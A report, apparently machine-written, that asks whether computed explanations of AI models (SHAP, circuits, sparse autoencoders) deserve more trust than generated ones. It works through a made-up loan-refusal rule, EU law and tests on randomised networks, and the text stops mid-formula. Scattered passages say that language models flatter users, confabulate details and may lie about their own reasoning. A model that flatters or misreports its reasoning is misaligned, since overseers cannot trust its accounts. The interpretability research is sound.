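# Does algorithmic provenance make an explanation of an AI model meaningful?

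## Computed explanations, generated explanations and the meanings of "meaningful"

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. Developers train today's models on data instead of writing their rules by hand, so nobody can find the reasons for an output in the program code. Researchers in explainable AI build methods for recovering those reasons, and researchers in the neighbouring field of mechanistic interpretability look for them in the model's internal parts. Lenders need explanations when a customer asks why they refused her a loan, and safety researchers need them to check whether a model is doing something its developers did not intend.

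The methods fall into two broad groups. A computed explanation is the output of a specified procedure run on the target model, the model being explained. A generated explanation is free text written by a language model, which may be the target model itself. The two kinds differ in provenance, or how they came about, which is separate from whether they are true. Many people trust computed explanations more because a fixed procedure seems to leave no room for invention. Whether that trust is justified depends partly on what they mean by "meaningful".

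Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and answer "approve" or "refuse". The idea is not far-fetched: *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares language models in this job with LightGBM, a conventional classifier built from decision trees. One applicant has three late payments on her record, debts of 14,000 euros and eight months in her current job. The model refuses her. Suppose also that its refusal score, unknown to anyone at the bank, follows a simple rule:

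*s* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

Here *a* stands for late payments (1 for her record, 0 for a clean one) and *b* for debt (1 for her debt, 0 for none). Either one alone brings the score to 1, and the model refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. Time in the job doesn't affect the score. No real language model is this simple, but anyone who knows the true rule can check each explanation against it.

### What explanations of the refusal look like

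The most common computed explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. Most attribution methods need a baseline, a reference input to compare with the real one. Here the baseline can be an applicant with a clean record and no debt. Four attribution methods come up often.

- A gradient method measures how much the score moves when one input changes very slightly. For this applicant it returns zero for late payments and zero for debt, because with one fault fully in place a slight improvement in the other makes no difference.
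- LIME makes altered copies of the application, collects the model's answers and fits a simple weighted sum to them, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. Late payments get a weight somewhere between 0 and 0.5, depending on how steeply the analyst discounts the more distant copies.
- SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one brings. Late payments bring a change of 1 when they come before debt and 0 when they come after it, so they get 0.5, and so does debt.
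- Integrated gradients starts at the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real application and adds up the gradients on the way. It too gives 0.5 to each.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that all of them rely on assumptions. An analyst has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, and which neighbourhood or path to explore. These decisions are analysis settings, which are choices made before running a procedure. The metric, the dataset and any cut-off threshold are also analysis settings. Changing a setting can change the result. If the bank compares this woman with an average applicant who carries some debt, say *b* = 0.4, SHAP gives 0.3 to each fault instead of 0.5.

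A circuit, unlike an attribution, describes the inside of a model. It is a small subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Circuit discovery automatically selects this subset by measuring the effect of changing each component or connection. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which tests circuits as evidence for regulators, counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model tiny by current standards. A circuit for the refusal might be a list of 200 connections, several of them running from the words "three late payments" to a late layer that raises the probability of "refuse". The list contains no description of what the connections do, so somebody has to write one.

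The same gap appears with sparse autoencoders. While the model processes the application, each layer holds a list of numbers, called an activation, at every position in the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to split an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that features are labelled after training, by inspection. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active, finds overdue bills and skipped instalments, and labels it "missed payments". The bank's analyst then reports that the "missed payments" feature was strongly active just before the refusal. A procedure computed only the activity in that report, and the label came from whoever inspected the texts.

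Generated explanations are in words from the start. The simplest is a rationale that the model writes after a refusal, when someone asks for the reason: "The applicant's short time in her job suggests an unstable income." *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* treats such texts as "unverified rationales" and checks them against SHAP. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which covers loan repayment among other financial predictions, likewise counts the features on which a model's explanation of itself agrees with its SHAP values. This is a sensible audit, but it measures whether the two explanations agree, not whether either is true. For example, the rationale "her debts alone were enough" would differ from SHAP's even split, but it is correct under the bank's rule.

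A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before it answers. It may look much like a rationale, with a line about the debts, a line about the late payments and then the refusal. Unlike a rationale written afterwards, the trace can influence the decision, because the model takes it as input while producing the answer. The trace may still leave out something that affected the decision.

Verbalizers are language models that take in another model's activation and describe it in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one to answer questions. The prompt contains the layer number, placeholder positions where the researchers insert the activations, and a question in ordinary English, such as "What is wrong with this application?" A natural language autoencoder, which needs no question, pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second model that has to rebuild the original activation from the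 verbalizer's description alone (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation resemble the original.

For the refused applicant, the description might be "credit application with repeated missed payments on a mortgage, assessment turning negative". Most of that is right, but she has no mortgage. That detail is a confabulation, a plausible statement in an explanation that is false of the target model or its input. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that natural language autoencoders make verifiably false claims about the input at a rate that does not fall with training. This can happen because the reward depends on the rebuilt activation, so a false detail does not lower the reward if the reconstructor can still use it.

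Banks can combine computed and generated explanations. An analyst might run SHAP and have a language model turn the ranking into a letter to the customer. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tests how well language models relay a ranking they are given and how well they work one out themselves. It recommends using them to narrate attribution rankings that an auditor can check, and advises against using them in place of the attribution method. Such a letter is a generated text about a computed result, and either the text or the result can be wrong.

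### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the target model's behaviour. *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Bogaert and Standaert, 2024) follows earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg in calling an explanation plausible if it is "understandable and convincing to the target audience". Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when only incidental things change, such as a random seed or a choice between two equally defensible settings.

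The rationale about the short time in her job is plausible because loan officers do worry about new jobs, but it is unfaithful because the rule contains no term for time in a job. A complete and correct circuit would be faithful, but the applicant would find it implausible because she couldn't understand it. A bank that prints "insufficient income" on every refusal letter gives a stable but false explanation.

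An explanation can also be faithful and unstable. One analysis of the refusal shows that the late payments were enough on their own, and another, run with different settings, shows that the debts were. Both are correct because either fault was sufficient. For the same reason, a quick check of faithfulness can mislead. The model still refuses the applicant if her time in her job is changed to eight years, or if her late payments are cleared but her debts remain. A tester who changes one thing at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the late payments matter as little as the job. To discover the mistake, the tester has to change both faults together.

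Instability is easy to confuse with a lack of identifiability, which means that the evidence allows more than one explanation. Suppose an auditor's files contain only applicants with both late payments and debt, all refused, and applicants with neither, all approved. Four rules fit those files equally well: refuse for late payments, refuse for debt, refuse only for both, or refuse for either. If the auditor picks one rule and repeats it every year, the explanation is stable, even though the other three still fit the evidence.

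Bogaert and Staertand measured one form of instability on a real model. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to sort news articles into information and opinion, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate versions, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and picked 20 texts that all 100 classified the same way. For each text they computed a map of the weight each word received. They then compared how much the average weight varied from word to word (the signal) with how much a given word's weight varied from one version of the model to another (the noise). For the texts they report, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.25. A logistic regression on 18 linguistic features always gave the same map, but it was right about 89% of the time, compared with 96% for CamemBERT.

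Those maps may still be faithful, because the 100 versions are different models and may rely on different words. If the bank retrains its model and the new version refuses the same woman for a different reason, the two conflicting explanations can each be true of their own model, but she will still want to know why the reason changed when nothing about her did.

### "Meaningful" in law and in standards

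The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a dispute similar to the loan example. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the logic, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that contradicted the refusal because, according to the court in Vienna that referred the case, it showed very good credit standing.

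The Court first compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" emphasise usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance, while the English word covers both intelligibility and value. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people put their view and contest the decision, and concluded that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. Giving the loan applicant the model's weights would therefore not be enough, but a letter saying that she would have got the loan with a clean record and no debts might satisfy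 the Court.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal sense of "meaningful". The expert appointed by the Viennese court also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's own, so that she could check what it told her. The Court's answer imposes no such duty, so she has a right to a true explanation but no general right to the means of verifying it.

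The EU AI Act adds a second right. Article 86(1) lets an affected person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, here the bank (*Article 86*, current text, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The bank must tell her what part the system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The article covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, so it can also apply when a loan officer makes the decision using the model's score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The article does not define "meaningful" or mention the inner workings of a model.

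Article 86 formally applies, since the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the article unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The trade body Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include systems for judging people's creditworthiness. While the amendment was still a proposal, the Commission explained in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The final text still postpones the classification rules, on which that reasoning rests. It also exempts operators of systems already on the market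 by 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, and sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A private bank that leaves an old model unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for it. For now, the applicant has a better claim under the GDPR.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "meaningful" more narrowly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs (Explanation), that the intended recipient understand them (Meaningful), that they correctly reflect how the system reached its output (Explanation Accuracy), and that the system operate only within the conditions for which its makers designed it (Knowledge Limits). Whether an explanation is meaningful therefore depends on the reader,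 so the circuit may be meaningful to the engineer who maintains the model but not to the applicant. Only Explanation Accuracy requires the explanation to be true. If the applicant understands the rationale about her eight months in the job, it is meaningful in NIST's sense even though it is inaccurate. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. If she would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but an explanation that correctly reflects how the system reached it is still accurate.

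### A working definition

NIST's sense of "meaningful" is too weak for judging whether provenance is a reason to trust an explanation, because a fluent falsehood can meet it. The legal sense requires truth but doesn't specify how to establish it. This report uses a stricter sense from here on. An explanation is meaningful if it makes a claim about the target model that could be false, there is evidence that the claim is true, and the reader can use it to predict or decide something. Whether an explanation is usable may depend on whether the reader is an applicant, an auditor or an engineer.

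The SHAP result, 0.5 for late payments and 0.5 for debt, is arithmetically correct. But the applicant might well read 0.5 as half of the reason and expect the score to drop by half if she clears her record of late payments. When she does, the score stays at 1 and the bank refuses her again. She had to guess what the model would do because the result came with no stated claim about it.

The sentence "clearing one fault will not help you, clearing both will" could be false, and the bank can test it by running the model three more times, once without the late payments, once without the debts and once without either. If it holds up, she knows that paying off her debts will not change this model's decision while the late payments stay on her record. The same three runs would test the sentence whether an analyst worked it out from the model's internals or the model wrote it when asked.

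## The argument for trusting an explanation because a fixed procedure produced it

Before anyone ran that test, many people would trust the sentence more if an analyst had worked it out from the model's internals than if the model had written it. They seldom spell out their argument for this. Its strongest form is below, with the conclusion numbered as a sixth premise for convenience.

1. The target model determines a computed explanation. Once an analyst has chosen a procedure and its settings, the result depends only on the model and the input.
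2. The procedure gives one answer, so analysts will agree. If two of them get different results from the same model, one has made a mistake that the other can find.
3. Nobody can bend the result to suit an interest. A bank would rather blame an applicant's debts than her postcode, but a formula returns the same scores whatever the bank hopes for.
4. The procedure reads its content off the model and makes nothing up. Every number in an attribution comes from something the model did.
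5. Generated explanations lack these properties. Their wording can change from one run to the next, training has rewarded the language model for answers that people like, and it can write sentences that correspond to nothing in the target model.
6. An overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check what a model does, may therefore rely on computed explanations but not on generated ones.

The following sections test these premises in turn. Someone could accept the first five and still ask whether the sixth follows from them. That depends on how a procedure being fixed relates to its result being true.

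### Where the argument comes from

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the fullest defence of premise 5. Sarkar calls an explanation "mechanismal" if it represents facts about how a model produces its output, and offers LIME and SHAP as examples. The text a language model writes when asked to explain itself is instead an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. The model produces this text by running again and predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. According to Sarkar, it can't inspect the weights and activations that produced its first answer, so the explanation can't reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". This is also true when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation, because the explanation is still predicted output, even if each influences the other.

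Sarkar gives the cautionary example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of non-existent cases supplied by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and received the answer that Westlaw and LexisNexis had them. The example doesn't quite fit, since the lawyers wanted to know whether the cases existed, not why ChatGPT had produced them, but it shows how easily people take a model's second output as a check on its first.

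Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) repeat a milder form of the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They find it unlikely that such an explanation reflects the model's workings, whereas Sarkar finds this "theoretically impossible". They add that language models tend to flatter the people they talk to. One use they propose for these models is to put the results of established explanation methods into plain words, with checks to stop the retelling from distorting them. The explanation's faithfulness would then come from the established method.

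Premise 4 has support from researchers who build verbalizers. In the Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) worry that their verbalizer could draw its own inferences and describe things the activation doesn't contain. They contrast it with sparse autoencoders and linear probes (weighted sums that each detect one property in an activation), which are simple linear operations and "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate". This claim is more modest than premise 4. It allows for some invention, and it covers the numbers a tool returns but not the labels people attach to them.

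The preference for fixed procedures is much older than language models. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces its history through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists and botanists learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud of their judgement and corrected flawed specimens to show the typical form. Later nineteenth-century atlas makers came to distrust that judgement and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in 1927, left the torn edges of his tissue samples in the pictures to show that he had not tampered with them. He admitted that drawings often had advantages, but held that photographs were far better as proof.

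Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity and sum it up as "Nonintervention, not verisimilitude". Many paintings looked more like their subjects than early photographs did, if only because they were in colour. People valued the photograph because nobody had interfered with it. Under premises 3 and 4, a computed explanation is also free of interference.

When X-ray pictures reached the courts, surgeons who feared malpractice suits pointed out that the image depended on where the operator had put the tube, the plate and the patient. A careless or dishonest operator could make a deformity look worse than it was, and one New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to the set-up. Human judgement now went into the set-up rather than into a drawing. An analyst who picks a baseline for SHAP is in much the same position as the operator.

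### Four things that "algorithmic" can mean

Someone who trusts an explanation because an algorithm produced it may mean that the explanation is repeatable, that the procedure is simple, that nobody trained the procedure to please people, or that the procedure has access to the model's internals. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others, and each supports a different part of the argument.

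A repeatable procedure returns the same output whenever it gets the same model, input and settings. This supports premise 2, but only for analysts who have already agreed on the settings. Two analysts who use different baselines for SHAP will get different explanations every time they run it.

Simplicity limits what a procedure can add. A linear probe for missed payments returns one number, so it can't invent a mortgage as the verbalizer did. But if the probe also responds to any mention of money, a high number doesn't mean the model has registered a missed payment.

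Chatbots are at particular risk of learning to please, because their developers reward them for answers that people rate highly. Attribution formulas have no such training, but some language models that write explanations also lack it. A natural language autoencoder, for example, is rewarded for rebuilding an activation, not for winning readers' approval. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its verbalizer may therefore report honestly even where the target model would lie. The verbalizer still confabulates, though, so errors remain even without an incentive to flatter.

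Sarkar's case rests on access to the model's internals. In a footnote, Sarkar remarks that mechanismal explanations usually come about mechanically but that this is "not relevant"; what matters to Sarkar is that they draw on the process they explain. But LIME, one of Sarkar's own examples, fits that description badly, because it uses only the model's answers and none of its weights or activations. The SHAP calculation for the applicant also needs only the model's scores. If these explanations count as grounded in the model, it must be because they depend on its behaviour in a known way.

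Language models also have more access to their own internals than Sarkar assumes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491. The researchers traced how its internal features influenced that answer and found that it had worked out 491 while reading the question, then relied more on this result than on the tool's. What a model writes can therefore depend on the results of its own earlier processing. They also cite work by their co-author Jack Lindsey, in which models could sometimes report a concept that was absent from the text but that the experimenter had inserted into their activations. Neither finding shows that a model can say why it refused a loan, but they do mean that the question has to be settled by experiment and not by an argument that it is theoretically impossible.

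### A language model without randomness

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then normally picks one partly by chance. The temperature setting controls how much chance is involved, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose the bank's model runs at temperature zero and its developer has published the weights. Anyone can then download the model, ask why it refused the applicant, and get the same sentence about her short time in her job.

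In practice, repeated runs may not match perfectly. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that identical inputs can give different outputs from run to run, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw answers in one experiment change with the numerical details of the computation. An engineer can remove that variation by also fixing the hardware and software.

This fixed procedure writes prose and meets the definitions of both "computed" and "generated". The weights and the prompt determine every word, which satisfies premise 1. Analysts who ask the same question get the same answer, which satisfies premise 2. But the sentence is false, because the bank's rule doesn't use time in a job. Anyone who trusts SHAP because it is a fixed procedure must either trust this sentence too or name another property of SHAP that justifies the trust.

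SHAP gives different numbers if the analyst changes the baseline, just as a model may give a different reason for its decision if the analyst rephrases the question. Both procedures are fixed only after somebody chooses the settings, so the model's sensitivity to phrasing isn't grounds for trusting SHAP over the model's own explanation. A better argument for SHAP, which doesn't depend on the procedure being fixed, is that researchers know what its numbers measure, whereas nobody knows how the model's explanation relates to its decision.

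### An exactly calculated horoscope

A program can use the time and place of the applicant's birth to calculate the positions of the planets to a fraction of a degree. A published table then assigns a character trait to each position, and hers is "careless with money". Two astrologers with the same program and table will get the same result. Neither she nor the bank had any influence on that result, because they can't change the planets' positions and the table is older than her application.

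This procedure produces true statements about planets, then turns them into statements about a person, with no evidence that the planets have anything to do with the person. Precise astronomy can't make up for that. Computed explanations can fail at the same step, as when the label "missed payments" turns the exact activity of a sparse autoencoder feature into a statement about the refusal.

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) uses a similar case to show that following a rule correctly is not enough to justify a belief. A quack logician, Elmer Fraud, teaches a student named Humperdink that any statement made of at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink applies the rule to such a statement and comes to believe the statement. It is certain to be true whenever he believes it, because its seventh alternative is "I exist", but he hasn't noticed that. Although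 Humperdink applied the rule correctly and his belief is true, Goldman counts the belief as unjustified because the rule is worthless.

Goldman's own view, reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory usually qualify, and wishful thinking doesn't. Reliabilism should appeal to anyone who values provenance, since Goldman describes it as a "Historical or Genetic theory" in which a belief's justification depends on its history. But the relevant part of that history is how often the process gets things right, not whether it follows a fixed rule. Goldman observes, for instance, that conclusions from a random sample are better justified than conclusions from a biased one. Two polls with random samples will rarely return the same figure, yet they deserve more trust than a poll of the pollster's same ten friends that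 gives the same result every year.

### A thermometer that nobody has calibrated

The thermometer is a harder case for the sceptic because it does respond to temperature. In 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Imagine instead a sealed glass tube of liquid with evenly spaced marks that nobody has compared with a known temperature. It is simple and repeatable, its readings don't depend on what anyone wants to hear, and it sits in the water, which is the equivalent of having access to a model's internals. But when the liquid stands at mark 40, the owner still can't tell whether the water will scald her hand.

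She can't even be sure that a higher mark means warmer water. Most liquids expand as they warm, but water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, so the level in a tube filled with water would fall. To make the readings useful, somebody has to put the tube in melting ice and then in boiling water and mark where the liquid stops.

The gradient method's result for the refused applicant is like a reading from this tube. The method correctly computes a gradient of zero for her late payments, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that they had no influence. An analyst who had tried the method on models with known rules would have learned that a feature can get a zero either because it has no influence or because another feature is masking it.

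*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) calls the two checks verification and validation. The paper is about computer simulations, which go through too many steps for any person to inspect. Verification establishes that the software correctly solves the mathematical model it implements, and validation establishes that the results match the world well enough for their intended use. An auditor can verify SHAP's 0.5 by redoing the calculation. To validate it, she would have to compare what readers conclude from 0.5 with what the bank's model does.

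Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's to such cases. Researchers may believe a simulation's results without following every step if the simulation is reliable, but they must also be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable, which Goldman did not require. The reasons can come from verification and validation, the record of earlier successes and failures, expert knowledge, or robustness, meaning agreement among models built in different ways. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the theory to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying them by showing their inner workings.

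Robustness sounds like premise 2 but is a stronger requirement. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that divided the population into connected groups. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second's estimate of the share of people affected was 5–10% higher. The agreement on timing is evidence because the two simulations could have disagreed. If two analysts run the same attribution method with the same settings, their agreement shows only that neither made a mistake in running it.

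An X-ray flattens a body into two dimensions, which distorts some shapes and hides others. In their discussion of Rudolf Grashey's atlases, Daston and Galison recount how radiologists learned which distortions to expect by X-raying a skeleton with metal tags on its parts. This calibration worked because the radiologists already knew where the tags were. A tester can calibrate an explanation method in the same way by using a target model whose rule the tester knows, such as the bank's.

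### From the output back to the fact

According to premise 1, the model determines the explanation. But an overseer starts with the explanation and wants to learn something about the model. Different models can produce the same explanation, as three possible rules for the bank show. In each rule, *a* stands for late payments and *b* for debt, as before, and the baseline is an applicant with neither.

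| Rule for the refusal score | SHAP for each fault | Score after clearing one fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fault is enough: *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.5 | 1 | Refused |
| The faults add up: (*a* + *b*) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Approved |
| Both faults are needed: *ab* | 0.5 | 0 | Approved |

All three rules give the applicant a score of 1, and SHAP divides it evenly in each case. She wants to know whether clearing her late payments will get her the loan, and she can't learn this from the even split alone. If she also knew that the bank's score was a plain sum, she could work out that clearing them would lower it to 0.5 and that the bank would approve her.

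Let *e* be the procedure's output and *C* the claim that a reader draws from it. A fixed procedure always yields the same *e* for the same model and input. Trust requires that *P*(*C* | *e*), the probability that the claim is true given that output, is high, and that the reader has evidence that it is. The horoscope is perfectly repeatable, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't change the probability that the applicant is careless with money. For the calibrated thermometer, *P*(*C* | *e*) is high and the owner knows why.

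Judging a belief by its origin alone is called the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) defends some arguments from origin, including those with an added premise that the process behind the belief is highly reliable. A causal connection between a belief and what it is about is not enough. In one of Klement's examples, an elaborate set of mirrors makes a cat under a mat appear to be on top of it, so the cat's position causes a false belief. A computed explanation can likewise depend on the target model throughout and still leave its reader with a false belief about that model.

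Klement also finds that origins seldom show a belief to be false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. We can conclude from an answer's source that it is probably wrong only if the source is wrong more often than right, and Klement suggests an astrologer's very detailed predictions as one of the rare examples. So even if premise 5 were entirely correct, it would leave the overseer without a reason to believe a generated explanation until she had tested it, but it would not show that the explanation is false.

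The overseer would also have to decide which process she was judging. Goldman concedes that his theory doesn't settle how broadly to define a process, and that the choice affects how reliable the process looks. Reading a SHAP score as the effect of clearing one fault works for every model whose score is a plain sum but fails for the bank's model, so a success rate for "SHAP" depends on the mix of models tested. A success rate for "a language model" has the same problem, because the term covers both the chatbot that gives the applicant's eight months in her job as the reason and a verbalizer trained quite differently. The overseer would therefore learn little about the explanation she has from a track record for all computed explanations, or for all generated ones.

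## Whether a computed explanation depends on what the model has learned

According to Premise 1, the target model determines a computed explanation. An engineer could test this by replacing the weights of the bank's model with random numbers. The layers and connections would stay the same, but the model would retain nothing it had learned about loans, and any refusal would be due to chance. If an explanation method still returned "late payments and debt", the analyst would have got that result whatever the bank had trained its model to do.

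Bayes' rule makes the point exact. With *e* again standing for the method's output, and *C* for the claim that the model learned to refuse people for late payments:

*P*(*C* | *e*) / *P*(not *C* | *e*) = [*P*(*e* | *C*) / *P*(*e* | not *C*)] × [*P*(*C*) / *P*(not *C*)]

If *e* is equally likely whether *C* is true or false, the first bracket equals 1, and running the method gives the analyst no further reason to believe *C*.

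### Scrambling an image classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a feature attribution that scores every pixel in an image and shows the scores as a picture. They applied the test to Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs.

1. Compute the saliency map of a photograph using the trained network.
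2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, one block of layers at a time, until no trained weights are left. This took 17 steps.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

One of their measures was rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. In a companion test, they randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

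Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from a late layer, both passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which works backwards through the network as the gradient method does but discards negative values on the way, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's, also failed. The maps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model. Given a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird, and a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird can easily mistake that outline for an explanation.

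When integrated gradients scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Without signs, the correlation stayed high, and the bird remained visible even after several blocks were randomized. This is because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel around a handwritten digit scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up in the map even when the gradients are noise.

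Guided backpropagation is as exact and repeatable as the plain gradient, so neither property shows which of the two responds to the weights.

### The task and the measure of similarity

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation by showing that the test's outcome depends on the task. In a photograph of a bird, a map that follows the classifier and a map that follows the edges may both outline the bird, so we can conclude little from their similarity. Yona and Greenfeld built images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from the maps of an untrained network. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason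 to prefer one to the other.

The result also depends on how the tester measures similarity, as Binder and colleagues argued in 2023. Integrated gradients, for example, pass if the tester takes the signs of the scores into account but look doubtful if she ignores them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to the maps of a new image classifier and found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than with rank correlation.

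The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model was therefore too strong. But someone with only ordinary photographs and one of the method's maps still can't tell whether the map reflects the classifier or the edges in the image. The test remains useful for rejecting a method for a particular job, but it is much less useful for ranking the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey include sanity-check failures among the common failure modes of attribution.

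### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

A sparse autoencoder doesn't produce a picture to inspect, so researchers usually judge its features by their labels. A language model labels a feature, then is given new examples with some words marked and decides, from the label alone, whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. The more often it is right, the higher the feature's automated interpretability score.

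Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether a high score requires a trained model. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
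- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either including or excluding the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input;
- a control in which every token received fresh random numbers each time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which Bricken and colleagues found that the scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones.

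Language has structure before any model processes it, which may explain the overlap. The word "trainers" enters a network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers turn that list into another fairly consistent one. An SAE can detect that second list, and Heap and colleagues found a feature for "trainers" in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model. An SAE on an untrained copy of the bank's model could also contain a feature active on the word "late". If someone labelled it "missed payments", the label would score well, even though this copy has never learned to refuse anyone.

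Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in randomised models they still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that an average score can't show that SAEs have found something real, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing real.

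Papers still use such scores as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model built to be easier to interpret, reports a score of 0.866 for the model's neurons, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.5 for guessing. The improvement over the ordinary model supports the claim that the new design makes neurons easier to label. But beating guessing doesn't show that the labels describe anything the model learned, because randomised networks can also beat guessing.

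### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers have the same problem. They list attribution, probes, SAEs and even circuit discovery among the methods that can return a plausible explanation of a random network. Their remedy is a significance test. The analyst picks a number *T* that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, then randomises the network *B* times and repeats the whole analysis on each copy. The p-value is

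*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

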